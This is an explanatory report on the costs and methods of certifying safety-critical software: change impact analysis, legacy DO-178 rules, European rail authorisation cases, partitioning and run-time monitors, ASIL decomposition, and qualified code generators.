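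Safety analysis delayed the MAX 10 after its certification flights were finished. In July 2026 Boeing had completed all of those flights but only 32% of its system safety assessments, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October 2026. New MAX aircraft must therefore have the improvements from October 2027 and the existing fleet by October 2029, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The deadline for the existing fleet is 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Boeing has 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 and is due to deliver the first to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027, according to Werner (2026) in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

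## Why certified software is rarely changed

Suppliers rarely change certified software because changing even a single number can require a long round of analysis, testing and paperwork, while an unchanged program usually needs little new evidence. Boeing had a similar reason to amend an old certificate for the 737, which kept much of the aircraft under older rules. Congress later exempted two MAX models from a newer rule on crew alerts.

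### One changed number

Suppose the maker of the imaginary brake controller wants to lower its limit for a plausible wheel speed from 250 knots to 240. Editing the code takes a minute, but the team must also do a change impact analysis to work out what else the change could affect and how much checking to repeat. The FAA (2003) listed ten analyses that such an assessment might involve.

The team follows the trace links to the affected requirement, code and tests. It also looks for other software that receives the wheel speed, since a cockpit display may rely on readings between 240 and 250 knots. The safety engineers have to confirm that no wheel can actually turn at 245 knots on landing. Other analyses cover memory, timing, the compiler version, new maintenance checks and the barriers between critical and less critical software. When only one number changes, most of these analyses will find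 nothing significant, but someone still has to do them and record the results.

The team then repeats part of the original work. It revises and reviews the requirement, the code and the tests, and runs new tests at 239, 240 and 241 knots. It also runs regression tests on anything the change could have affected, remeasures structural coverage of the changed code, and updates the index and summary for the regulator. Components that the analysis shows to be unaffected keep their approval, so a good analysis avoids much of the testing.

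Some changes also need further review by the regulator. Under the 2003 guidance, a company could make a minor change without further oversight, but it still had to verify the change and send the FAA a description. For example, a minor change could adjust how strongly a controller responds, within a range covered by the original tests. The number of lines changed did not determine whether a change was minor. The 240-knot limit would probably not count as minor, because it alters a safety check in Level A software.

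The ten analyses come from the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), which the agency replaced in March 2018. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) is not binding but covers many of the same topics, including changes of tools and processors.

Chip makers often stop producing a processor long before the aircraft that use it retire. If a replacement runs the same program at a different speed or needs different object code, the team has to repeat much of the testing, even if the company does not want to change its software. Buying a large stock of the old chips can be cheaper.

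### Why improvements wait for each other

Much of the work for a release costs about the same whether it contains one change or ten. If F is the fixed cost of the release, n the number of changes in it and c the further cost of each change, then:

average cost per change = F / n + c

Suppose, with invented figures, that F is $400,000 and c is $10,000.

| Changes in the release | Average cost per change |
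|---|---|
| 1 | $410,000 |
| 2 | $210,000 |
| 5 | $90,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 |
| 20 | $30,000 |

Releasing a single improvement worth $50,000 would lose the company $360,000. Ten such improvements released together would break even. If engineers think of one a month, the first waits nine months for the tenth. An improvement worth less than $10,000 is never worth including, while a correction worth more than $410,000, perhaps because it ends a grounding, can be released alone. If the fixed cost fell to $80,000, two $50,000 improvements would break even.

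The formula makes large batches look better than they are, because changes can interfere with each other and a fault is harder to trace when 20 things have changed at once. It also leaves out what a small gain in safety is worth to passengers.

Siemens Mobility describes one such batch of changes on a German train. The operator was upgrading the train's equipment for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed and brakes it if the driver goes too fast. The same project included corrections to an older German control system and a change based on a notice the German regulator had issued in August 2014. The upgrade had to pass compatibility checks that European rules introduced only in 2019, so that change came about five years or more after the notice. Approval costs may not have been the only reason for the wait.

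### Old software under old rules

Aviation regulators limit the cost of change by letting companies keep older methods. DO-178C dates from 2011, but the FAA still allows a company to write entirely new software with a process designed for DO-178B, the 1992 edition, on six conditions:

- The process has no known deficiencies, such as unresolved findings from an audit.
- The company has already used it for certified software at the same level or a higher one.
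- If the company will use model-based development, object-oriented programming or formal methods, the FAA has accepted its process for them on an earlier project.
- The FAA has also accepted its way of handling configuration data, or the company sets up a new one under DO-178C.
- Neither the process nor the development environment has changed significantly.
- The company does not claim that the software meets DO-178C.

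EASA's conditions are almost identical, except that EASA itself, rather than the FAA, must have previously accepted the techniques and data. The condition about significant changes gives companies a reason not to modernise, because a large enough improvement to the process or its tools can require them to move everything to DO-178C. Even changing the computer that runs a qualified test tool can require an impact analysis of the tool.

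Approved software can last even longer. Some of it was approved under the first two editions of the standard, published in 1982 and 1985. To reuse such software unchanged, a company must check its service record, resolve any safety problems and show that its old level is high enough for the new use. The original approval may then stand, even in a different aircraft. The FAA now accepts software approved at Level 2 under the 1985 edition for Levels B, C and D. In 2003 it did so automatically only for Level C and below.

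If the company modifies the old software, it must first carry out an impact analysis. It may then make the change under the edition of DO-178 that applied to the original approval, provided that it has kept the old plans, processes and development environment and can still use them. Any newer techniques it uses must already have been accepted, and it may not claim to meet DO-178C. If it fails any of these conditions, it must bring all its processes up to DO-178C before making the change. A supplier that can no longer use a 30-year-old compiler may therefore face a much larger fixed cost for its next correction, however small.

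These concessions weaken the safety evidence. The 1985 edition called for tests of the program's logic but set no measure of how thorough they had to be. In 2003 the FAA wanted companies to apply DO-178B to significant changes when they moved older software to an aircraft approved under DO-178B. The current circular lets them use the original edition if they meet the conditions. A stricter rule would produce better evidence for each change, but it would also give companies another reason not to change the software.

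### Three approvals on Europe's railways

A changed product may also have to meet rules introduced since it was certified. *Amendment of the CCS TSI 2019*, by Schuster (2019), who led a suppliers' working group on certification, describes ETCS projects in which correcting an error meant a "tedious and expensive" authorisation, often because new requirements had come into force since the first authorisation.

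Siemens built a Vectron locomotive in 2020 and wanted to use it in Belgium, which required newer software for its European Train Control System (ETCS). The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) had already approved a locomotive type with that software, so approval of this one should have taken about a month. Siemens applied on 20 January 2021. ERA refused on 25 February because the locomotive's ETCS followed an older set of specifications, Baseline 2, and ERA held that since the end of 2020 any upgraded ETCS had to follow Baseline 3.

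Siemens appealed, and the ERA Board of Appeal upheld its grounds on 5 October, more than eight months after the application (*Findings of the Board of Appeal*, 2021). The board found that the deadline applied only to newly built vehicles. ERA had relied on a note in an annex, but the board thought unclear rules should not count against the company that has to follow them.

Siemens said the refusal affected 246 locomotives and cost up to €400,000 a day, or about €1,600 per locomotive. This is less than the €2,400 a day that EU-Rail's *Intermediate Deliverable 2025* (2026), from a European rail partnership, assumes for a vehicle out of use. But the locomotives could still work outside Belgium, so the true loss may have been well below Siemens's maximum. Siemens also warned that ERA's reading of the rules would block even safety-related corrections to older units. Moving them to Baseline 3 would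 have been a much larger job. The average cost of updating ETCS on a vehicle rose from €200,000 in 2018 to €400,000 in 2022, according to a European Commission study cited in Railway PRO's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU*.

In the second case, the French national railway SNCF replaced a radio module on 5,000 vehicles with one that resists interference from mobile phone networks. It bought the same module for the whole fleet, and in 90% of cases the radio carried only voice. But the vehicles belonged to 132 types, and each type needed its own authorisation. SNCF grouped the types into 12 categories, so it needed only 12 certificates from independent assessors, but the law did not allow it to combine the authorisations. EU-Rail estimates that a single process for many types would cut the overhead of assessment and authorisation to less than a third.

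EU-Rail's estimates for the next generation of train radios suggest that the cost of approval per vehicle depends heavily on how many vehicles share an approval. EU-Rail puts certification at €2.5 million and authorisation at €500,000 for each vehicle type, plus some radio tests. Each further vehicle of the type costs about €1,000 to authorise. With an average of 20 vehicles to a type, approval costs roughly €150,000 per vehicle, while buying and installing the radio costs about €115,000. With 200 vehicles to a type, approval would cost about €16,000 per vehicle. These preliminary figures cover equipment and software together and come from a working group that was looking for ways to simplify approval.

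In the third case, a locomotive leasing company began replacing radios in 2022. ERA and some national authorities agreed at first that the job was simple enough not to need an independent safety assessment. After the target date for a decision passed, the Slovak authority said an assessment was mandatory. ERA changed its view, the approval period started again, and the project lost more than six months. Across the programme, unplanned certification and authorisation work added an average of €150,000 to €200,000 per type. The delay came from a disagreement between regulators about which rules applied, which a company cannot easily budget for. EU-Rail does not record whether the assessment found any fault in the new radios.

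European regulators have tried to make small corrections easier. According to Schuster, rules introduced in 2019 let a manufacturer correct an ETCS error without a new authorisation if the correction preserves or restores the intended functions. The manufacturer still needs an independent safety assessment, but it can apply the rules in force at the original approval. This did not help Siemens, which had classed its update as needing a new authorisation. The 2023 rules, published on EUR-Lex, call for a set procedure for putting corrections to the ETCS specifications into products. They also require at least five years' notice of new functions (Hernandez and Malfait, 2024, *ERTMS Specifications inside CCS TSI 2023/1695*). The suppliers' association, UNIFE (2026), still objects to full re-authorisation as the default for changes, especially to older vehicles.

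### The case for leaving software alone

Software that has run for years without trouble has evidence in its favour that a new version lacks. If a program has flown for 10 million hours without a dangerous failure, any change, strictly speaking, restarts that count. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than three years to rebuild the record. The FAA accepted in 2003 that service experience could reduce concern about hidden errors in the parts that a change had not affected, but this argument depends on how well the impact analysis identifies those parts.

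Changes also introduce faults, as the developers of the F-35's 30R08 software found. But they were changing a great deal at once, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk of a small, careful correction. Comparing the risk of updating certified software with the risk of delaying an update would require the rate of new failures after updates and the harm done by known faults before they were corrected. The three rail cases cover delays and costs but not failures.

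The argument from experience is weaker when the surroundings change. The FAA gives the example of a computer that measures airspeed and altitude on small piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet. If a manufacturer installs it on a business jet flying at 50,000 feet, its service record is weak evidence of how it will behave, and the FAA wanted a new assessment. The surroundings of ETCS software change whenever a train runs on an unfamiliar line. Schuster explains that each country's railway designs its trackside equipment by its own rules, so software that works well on one line can go wrong on another without being altered. With the older national systems, engineers usually adapted the rest of the train to the approved equipment, partly to avoid endangering its approval.

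Leaving software alone is therefore more reasonable for a brake controller in an unchanging aircraft than for ETCS on an international locomotive. It is hardest to defend when the fault is a security weakness. Unlike an ordinary fault, a security weakness becomes more dangerous once attackers learn of it, so waiting for the next batch of changes is riskier. Schuster cites security threats as a particular reason to correct software quickly. Security has also added to the work in aviation. The AIA (2022), which represents American aerospace manufacturers, notes that companies must now consider security when they assess a change to a certified aircraft, and that the guidance for doing so does not fit their existing impact analyses.

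## Confining critical functions to a small certified part

Developers can avoid much of the cost of strict assurance by keeping the critical software small and partitioning it from the rest of the product, so that a fault in one part cannot affect the other. They can then build the rest to a lower integrity level and change it without reassessing the critical part.

### The arithmetic of mixed levels

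The total effort is the sum, over all the parts, of each part's size divided by the productivity at its level:

total effort = size₁ / rate₁ + size₂ / rate₂ + …

The midpoints of Rockwell Collins's daily rates are 7.5 lines per person at Level A and 44.5 at Level D. At these rates, a 100,000-line product would take about 13,300 person-days if written entirely at Level A. If only 10,000 lines are critical and the rest can be Level D, it would take about 3,400 person-days (1,333 for the critical lines and 2,022 for the rest).

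The software that enforces the separation also has to be Level A, because the critical part depends on it. If this layer is 10,000 lines long, the total rises to about 4,700 person-days. The saving shrinks as the critical share grows:

| Critical share of the 100,000 lines | Person-days, including the separation layer | Compared with all Level A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,700 | −65% |
| 30% | 6,900 | −48% |
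| 50% | 9,100 | −32% |
| 70% | 11,300 | −15% |
| 90% | 13,600 | +2% |

Partitioning also saves less if Level A costs only a little more than Level D. The daily rates imply that Level A costs about six times as much, which is probably too high, while AFuzion's estimates imply only about 1.5 times. At AFuzion's ratio, the design with 10% critical code saves 20% instead of 65%.

Solcept advises separating the safety functions wherever possible, so that its cost factors apply only to them. But it considers those factors too optimistic for products with few safety functions, because the processes, the documents and the protection against hardware faults don't shrink in proportion to the code. The 1,333 days for the small critical part are therefore probably too few.

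### Keeping programs apart on one computer

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each major function, such as the autopilot. The functions shared almost nothing, so faults rarely spread, but the hardware was expensive and heavy. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, according to Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for NASA and the FAA. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) instead runs several functions on a shared computer. Without partitioning, the developer would have to assure all of them to the level of the most critical one.

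Partitioning can also help within a single function. If all the software in an autopilot has to be Level A, its makers have a reason to leave out inessential features, even ones that might improve safety, such as continuous self-tests or extra information for the pilot.

Rushby's "Gold Standard" for partitioning requires a system to contain faults as well as if every partition had its own processor and dedicated lines to the others. He also gives a version that is easier to test, in which the software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. A supplier can then test its program with the other partitions empty and expect the same results in the finished aircraft. This version needs some adjustment for programs that are meant to exchange data.

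Separation in memory relies on the memory management unit, hardware that checks each access by a program against a table of permitted addresses. Only the kernel, a small program at the core of the system, can change the table. The Soviet Phobos 1 spacecraft lacked this protection. By Rushby's account, its operators lost the spacecraft when data from a keyboard overflowed into memory belonging to a critical flight-control function. Some devices write to memory directly without going through the unit, so engineers have to restrict them separately.

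To separate partitions in time, the kernel can give each one a fixed slot, for example 20 milliseconds in every 100, and use a timer to take back control at the end. This stops a program stuck in a loop from blocking the others. Smaller disturbances are harder to eliminate. If a signal for one partition arrives during another's slot, even recording it for later uses some of that slot. A strict design therefore holds such signals back, or has each program check for them during its own slot.

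Programs in different partitions may communicate only over links that the system's designers have authorised. When several computers share a data line, a faulty one could also transmit constantly and shut out the rest. To prevent this, Rushby proposes a separate device, with its own clock and copy of the transmission timetable, that controls each computer's access to the line.

Two documents support this approach in civil aviation. ARINC 653 standardises the interface between application programs and a partitioned operating system, which makes programs easier to move between computers. Compliance does not assure robust partitioning, according to a passage of the standard quoted by Rapita Systems, so the developer needs further evidence that the partitions hold. DO-297 covers the development and approval of IMA systems, and the FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* lists a circular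 on how to use it. The committee behind DO-297 wanted a company to be able to change one application and retest only what had changed.

A security project provides one of the best public demonstrations of partitioning. In 2013, professional attackers hired by the American defence research agency DARPA gained enough control of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a self-flying helicopter, to crash or divert it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that researchers had mathematically proved correct. They first ran the old software unchanged on top of seL4, then divided it into three partitions, and finally rewrote the most important parts, including the link to the ground station. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have weaknesses. During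 a flight in February 2017, the attackers had full control of the camera partition from the start but could not affect the safety of the flight.

The article puts the cost of building such systems below that of traditional testing, but it gives no figures in hours or dollars, and its authors helped develop the technology. The project also focused on resisting attackers rather than satisfying DO-178C. It shows that separation can work on a real aircraft, but it is weak evidence about certification costs.

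### Approving a component once

Many products need much the same separation layer, so it makes sense to buy one. But the FAA approves software only as part of a system, so the maker of an operating system traditionally had to resubmit its evidence, or justify its earlier approval again, for every new system. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the agency still lists as active, offers an alternative.

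The developer first gets the component approved as part of a real product. For each DO-178B objective, the developer states whether the component meets it fully, partly or not at all, and what work remains for the company that installs it. After approving the product, the FAA issues an acceptance letter for the component. Another company can then use the component without a new FAA review of its data, as long as the component is unchanged, the new use stays within the letter's limits and no new safety concerns arise. That company still has to repeat checks that depend on its own computer, including timing, memory use and integration tests.

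The letter also helps protect trade secrets, because the second company doesn't need to see all the original evidence. The main obstacle is that the first company does extra work that may help a competitor.

Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported early industry reactions. A manager at Rockwell Collins said that getting software approved for reuse at a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification, so the potential savings were large. BAE Systems had considered the new reuse scheme for parts of the S-92 helicopter's flight controls and found that it would cost more than the traditional route. Its director of software engineering thought a company with four or five very similar applications might benefit. These were forecasts and estimates from companies that had barely used the scheme, and they do not show how much it has saved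 since.

Whether a separation layer saves money depends heavily on its size. LynuxWorks, which was seeking Level A acceptance for its operating system, said that one person could scrutinise about 20 lines a day and that a kernel might have 100,000 to 200,000 lines. That is 5,000 to 10,000 person-days of scrutiny, more than the whole partitioned product requires in the example above. In that example, the layer stops saving money at about 75,000 lines if its cost falls on a single product. A large operating system therefore saves money only if many products share its cost, while a kernel the size of seL4 could pay for itself in one product.

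### Splitting a requirement in a car

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets developers divide one strict requirement between two independent elements with lower integrity levels, a method called ASIL decomposition. Each element must meet the original safety requirement by itself. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one each at C and A, or one each at D and QM (ordinary good practice).

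Suppose a car's electric steering lock must never engage while the car is moving, and this requirement is ASIL D. The main controller could send the locking command only when the car is stationary, and a separate circuit could cut power to the lock's motor whenever the wheels turn. Either safeguard prevents the accident, so both could be ASIL B. But if both take the car's speed from the same sensor, a single fault could defeat them together, and the developer cannot use the lower levels. The developer also has to integrate and test the combination to the original ASIL D.

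Beecher's multipliers give a rough idea of the saving. Two ASIL B elements of the same size would cost 4 to 8 times the baseline, compared with 10 times or more for a single ASIL D element. Splitting the requirement between an ASIL C element and an ASIL A element would cost 6.5 to 11 times the baseline and might save nothing. These figures exclude the work of showing that the two elements are independent and any extra hardware in each car.

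### A simple program that can take over

The split between D and QM resembles a design in which a simple, trusted program supervises a complex one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a developer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The fast one runs first, inside a barrier that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the items, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

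Sha's Simplex architecture tests each command to an aircraft's controls by checking whether a simple controller could still recover if the aircraft carried out the command. If it could not, the system rejects the command. This is easier than checking whether the command is the right one, which is often impossible. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

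The American standards body ASTM standardized this approach, called run-time assurance, in F3269. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, although it may also suit some piloted aircraft. A monitor watches the aircraft or the complex function, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when either leaves its safe bounds. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the assurance level the job requires, such as Level A, but the complex function can have a lower level or none.

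In return, the developer has to write extra software and may have to restrict what the aircraft does. Every condition in which the complex function operates requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to build it or rule out flying in that condition. For example, a drone that can recover only by landing might have to avoid places where it cannot land.

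The system's layout also matters. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) considers a design that puts the monitor, the complex function, and the processing of inputs and outputs inside the same boundary. The developer must then either raise the complex function to the monitor's level of assurance, at greater cost, or accept a monitor that is no more trustworthy than the function it checks.

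ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists a lower cost and schedule burden among the benefits, because developers can revise the complex function quickly during and after the first certification. This would relieve the pressure to save up changes for one large release. The claim is plausible, but ASTM gives no measurements. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) argues that a trusted monitor could let engineers use new kinds of controller sooner, since methods of verifying them have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers.

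There is some measured evidence on how well such checks work, but not on how much they save. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an experiment, published in 1985, that added checks and alternative routines to a naval command system of about 8,000 lines. The additions dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%, but made the program larger and slower. The experimenters blamed their prototype recovery method for part of the shortfall in handling failures.

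### Where the separation fails

Partitions are hardest to maintain when programs run at the same time on different cores of one chip. The cores usually share the route to memory and often a cache, a small store of recently used data. A Level D program on one core can use these so heavily that a Level A program on another runs late, even though neither touches the other's data. A Level A program that needs 6 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond slot when it runs alone would miss its deadline if interference doubled that time.

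The team can try to work out the longest delay that interference between cores could cause, which is difficult because chip makers design for average speed. Rushby noted in 1999 that the worst case was often twice the average even on the processors of that time. The team can instead leave much of each time slot empty or turn off some cores, but that wastes hardware that integrated modular avionics (IMA) was supposed to save. FAA and EASA guidance on multicore processors now calls for applicants to identify and control this interference.

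A common cause can also make two seemingly independent elements fail together. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft manually about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without this problem.

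Writing two different versions of a program gives limited protection because both can contain the same faults. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students wrote programs to the same requirements, and more of the programs shared faults than chance would explain. Students are a poor guide to professional avionics teams, but professionals working from the same wrong requirement can also make the same mistake. According to Ashmore and colleagues, developers working under DO-178C usually treat different versions as extra protection, because nobody can normally measure how different the versions are. An avionics developer therefore cannot count on two cheaper programs to replace an expensive one.

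Separately approved parts still have to work together. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) observed that regulators had no established basis for certifying software components separately from their use in a particular aircraft. The FAA's acceptance letters have since made this easier for some components, but they leave the integration work to the company that uses the component. The formula at the start of this section omits that work, some of which is hard to predict because mechanisms for coping with hardware faults can work well in each part and still fail in combination.

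Partitioning also worsens the consequences of misjudging which functions are critical. If safety engineers discover late in the example project that 20,000 of the 90,000 Level D lines are critical, the team may have no evidence about their detailed requirements or code, and developing them at Level A could take another 2,700 person-days, more than half the original total. If nobody discovers the mistake, the partitions offer little protection, because they stop a program from corrupting other programs but not from sending a harmful command over an authorised link. Boeing had underestimated the danger of MCAS, which had authority to move the 737 MAX's stabiliser. A monitor could have limited that movement, but only if someone had recognised the danger and specified the limit.

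## Generating certified code from models

A company can try to reduce the cost of each line of critical code, rather than the amount of critical code, by using a tool that generates it from a diagram. If the regulator accepts that the tool translates diagrams correctly, nobody has to check the translation by hand. One vendor says this halves development costs. Independent evidence is limited, but it suggests that much of the saving comes from using the diagram and less from generating the code.

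### From a drawing to a program

Many aerospace engineers draw control software as diagrams in tools such as Simulink, from MathWorks, or SCADE, from Ansys. This is called model-based development, and the diagram is called a model. A model consists of boxes joined by lines. Each box does a simple operation, such as adding two values or comparing one with a limit, and each line carries a value that the software recalculates in every cycle, perhaps 100 times a second.

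The wheel-speed check in the imaginary brake controller would need only a few boxes. An AND box combines "the reading has jumped" with "the aircraft has been on the ground for two seconds", and an OR box combines the result with "the reading is above the limit". If the OR box's output is true, a switch passes on the last good reading instead of the new one. The engineer stores that reading with a box that delays a value by one cycle, which in SCADE needs a starting value. The engineer therefore has to decide what happens if the first reading is bad, which the English requirement ("keep using the last good one") did not cover.

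The accepted speed then goes to the control law, the rule that turns measurements into commands. A simple control law subtracts the wheel's speed from its target speed, multiplies the difference by a fixed number and eases the brake by the result.

Next, the engineer simulates a landing on a desktop computer. If the two-second condition were missing, the model would reject good readings at touchdown, and the engineer could correct it before generating any code. Once the model behaves as intended, the generator turns it into source code, often in C.

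*Model Checking Flight Control Systems* (Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues) describes this process at Airbus, where a generator writes most of the flight-control code from SCADE models. Programmers still write some of it by hand, including the code behind many of the boxes in the models, which Airbus verifies to Level A.

### Which checks disappear

A code generator is a kind of compiler, so a developer has two ways to justify relying on it. According to Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016), in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a report for the FAA, the developer can qualify the generator under DO-330, the standard for tool qualification, or verify the generated code by testing or proof. The choice determines how much manual work remains:

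| Step | Hand-written code | Unqualified generator | Qualified generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the requirements | yes | yes | yes |
| Review the design or model | yes | yes | yes |
| Write the code | yes | tool does it | tool does it |
| Review the code against the design | yes | yes | no |
| Test against the detailed requirements | on the code | on the code | partly on the model |
| Measure structural coverage | on the code | on the code | largely on the model |
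| Test on the target computer | yes | yes | yes |

Engineers still have to test generated code on the target computer because a model leaves out some features of the real machine. In SCADE and several similar languages, they model each calculation as finishing before anything outside the software can change. They then have to confirm that the real processor is fast enough for this to hold, and consider possible compiler errors. Ansys sells a kit that checks the compiler on a representative sample of generated code.

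The low-level tests are more contentious. Esterel Technologies, which sold SCADE before Ansys did, claimed that generating code would save the 20% of development effort spent on hand coding, and that a qualified generator would save another 30% by eliminating unit testing, the testing of small pieces of code. With formal verification added, it put the total saving at 60%.

Heimdahl and colleagues call these estimates "somewhat unrealistic". They put coding at about 5% of the cost, based on limited data and conversations with manufacturers, while industry estimates put it at 20% to 25%. They also argue that a model detailed enough to generate code is a program in another notation, so it needs testing as thorough as a program does. A qualified generator guarantees only that the code does what the model does. Their argument seems right, although engineers can probably run and repeat tests more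 cheaply on a desktop model than on flight hardware.

DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, has not settled the disagreement over how to treat generated code. Heimdahl and colleagues interpret it as requiring developers to treat generated code like any other code, while Ansys' *Methodology Handbook / SCADE Suite with DO-178C Objectives* describes how using the company's qualified code generator reduces verification work. Both can be right if generated code has to meet the usual objectives but the tool's qualification counts as evidence that the code meets some of them.

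### Where the 50% comes from

The best-known figure for savings from SCADE is 50%, but its baseline is unclear. In the Esterel white paper *Efficient Development of Airborne Software with SCADE Suite*, Camus and Dion (2003) promise a 50% cost reduction compared with traditional development. The company's press release *Airbus Selects Esterel Technologies for Design and Verification of A380* instead reports a 50% saving on the "overall design cycle" for the A340-600's secondary flight controls, which could mean time rather than money.

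*Cost effectiveness of formal methods in the development of avionics systems* (Pilarski, 1998) appears to be the earliest account of the Airbus savings. Pilarski, who worked for Aerospatiale, one of the companies behind Airbus, claims significant savings in the abstract but gives no percentage there. Aerospatiale had used another graphical tool, SAO, before it adopted SCADE, so the 50% figure might be relative to SAO rather than to hand coding.

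Camus and Dion also start from a high baseline. They put 10,000 lines of Level B software at 16 person-years, or about 3 lines per person per day. Rockwell Collins's midpoint for Level B was 14 lines a day, which comes to 3.2 person-years for the same amount of code. Even after a 50% saving, Camus and Dion's figure would be 8 person-years, two and a half times Rockwell Collins's.

Another Airbus comparison has a clearer design. Naks, Olive and Ssi Yan Kai (2009), in *Automatic code generator speeds development of safety-critical real-time embedded systems*, report that Airbus compared two similar developments, one coded by traditional methods and one with 75% of its code generated. They report that the second cost a third as much and took a quarter of the time, but they were partners in a project to build a code generator, so they had an interest in the result.

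These savings are surprisingly large. If cost is proportional to the amount of code, the hand-written quarter alone would cost 25% of the original total. That leaves only 8% for the generated three quarters, so each generated line would cost about a ninth as much as a hand-written one. By the same reasoning, the schedule could shrink to a quarter only if the generated code took no time. Perhaps the hand-written part of the second project was unusually easy, or the two programs were less similar than the comparison assumes.

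### Helicopters and a boat

Vendors report smaller or narrower gains from helicopter projects. Ansys says that the engine maker Turbomeca cut development time by 30% and halved the number of open problems on certified versions. But Turbomeca had also introduced new requirements management and automated testing, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the code generator. MathWorks' *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based Design* reports that software testing for the EC130 took two thirds less time. Airbus engineers reused the tests they had written for the model.

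For the Bell 525, Bell still reviewed the generated code and tested it with the same cases as the model. MathWorks' *Bell Helicopter Develops World’s First Commercial Fly-by-Wire Helicopter* reports that initial integration took one week instead of about ten. Developers can evidently get some of the benefits of modelling while still checking the code. However, vendors' success stories rarely include customers with disappointing results, and none of these three reports an overall saving in money.

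Academic evidence is independent but provides little information about cost. For *Automated Code Generation for Safety-Related Applications*, Gluch and Kornecki had three graduate students build the same boat autopilot with three different generators. Compiling the code and loading it onto the target computer took 39% to 50% of their effort, compared with 10% to 20% for modelling. The students were new to the tools, and nobody wrote the autopilot by hand for comparison.

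The three generators produced 680, 1,356 and 3,656 lines of code from the same design. Lines per day is therefore a poor measure of productivity for generated code, since the tool that produced the most code would score best. The difference also matters when the generator is unqualified, because a reviewer could have five times as much code to read.

The best evidence on why models save money comes from Rockwell Collins. Heimdahl and colleagues describe how its engineers found many ambiguous or inconsistent requirements while modelling flight-guidance software. The engineers corrected these early, so later tests revealed few faults and the team had little to redo. Rockwell Collins also checked its models mathematically, which makes it hard to measure how much modelling alone contributed. But an earlier team led by Leveson had clarified the requirements for an airliner collision-avoidance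 system using a model without a code generator.

The planners of the Brazilian flight-control program assumed that their qualified tools, including a code generator, would reduce effort by 22% (a factor of 0.78). The project still needed considerably more effort than they had estimated.

### How many projects pay for a qualified generator

An error in a generator could put the same fault into every program it writes, and with a qualified generator nobody reads the code to catch it. The supplier therefore has to show that the tool translates every box and a wide range of combinations correctly. Each later change to the tool requires more of this work. Taft (2016), in *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator*, names testing as a major part of the cost. Taft's employer, AdaCore, sells such a generator.

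Suppose a company already has an unqualified generator and is deciding whether to qualify it. If Q is the cost of qualification, E the effort of a typical project, s the share of that effort that qualification saves, and u the cost per project of keeping the tool qualified, the number of projects needed to break even is:

N = Q / (s × E − u)

At the midpoint of Rockwell Collins's range, 100,000 lines of Level A code take 61 person-years. This example also assumes, using invented figures, that qualification takes 30 person-years and upkeep takes 2 person-years per project.

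| Share of effort saved | Net saving per project, in person-years | Projects to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Esterel's figure for unit testing) | 16.3 | 2 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 8 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 29 |

Qualification never pays for itself below about 3%. Whether to qualify a generator depends almost entirely on how many tests it replaces, and the vendors and their critics disagree about that. Heimdahl and colleagues think most companies would do better with an unqualified generator, which is cheaper and easier to change.

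A generator is easier to justify financially if many companies share the cost. If 20 customers split the 30 person-years equally, each would break even after two projects at a saving of only 5%, excluding the vendor's profit. Ansys (2013) reports that safety authorities had accepted SCADE's generators in five industries, from aviation to nuclear power. Some large firms still build their own, such as Thales, which qualified a generator for Level B avionics software, according to Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017).

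### Errors in the model

A qualified generator reproduces any mistake in the model. The ground spoilers of the Airbus A380 are panels on the wing that rise after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels, and they must not extend in flight. Bochot and colleagues describe an early design in which a particular combination of pilot actions and an unusual flight path could violate this rule. Tests of the model missed the flaw because they did not cover such flight paths. Engineers found it later, in laboratory tests with real equipment, when corrections cost more.

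Automation may also remove an accidental check, because a programmer who writes code by hand sometimes notices that a requirement makes no sense. Heimdahl and colleagues raise this possibility but say the size of the effect is unknown. They also warn that engineers often edit generated code to make it run faster, which invalidates the assurance that came from qualifying the generator. AdaCore, which uses the finding to promote its own generator, says that six in ten companies making high-integrity software either translate their models by hand or process the generated code further with other tools.

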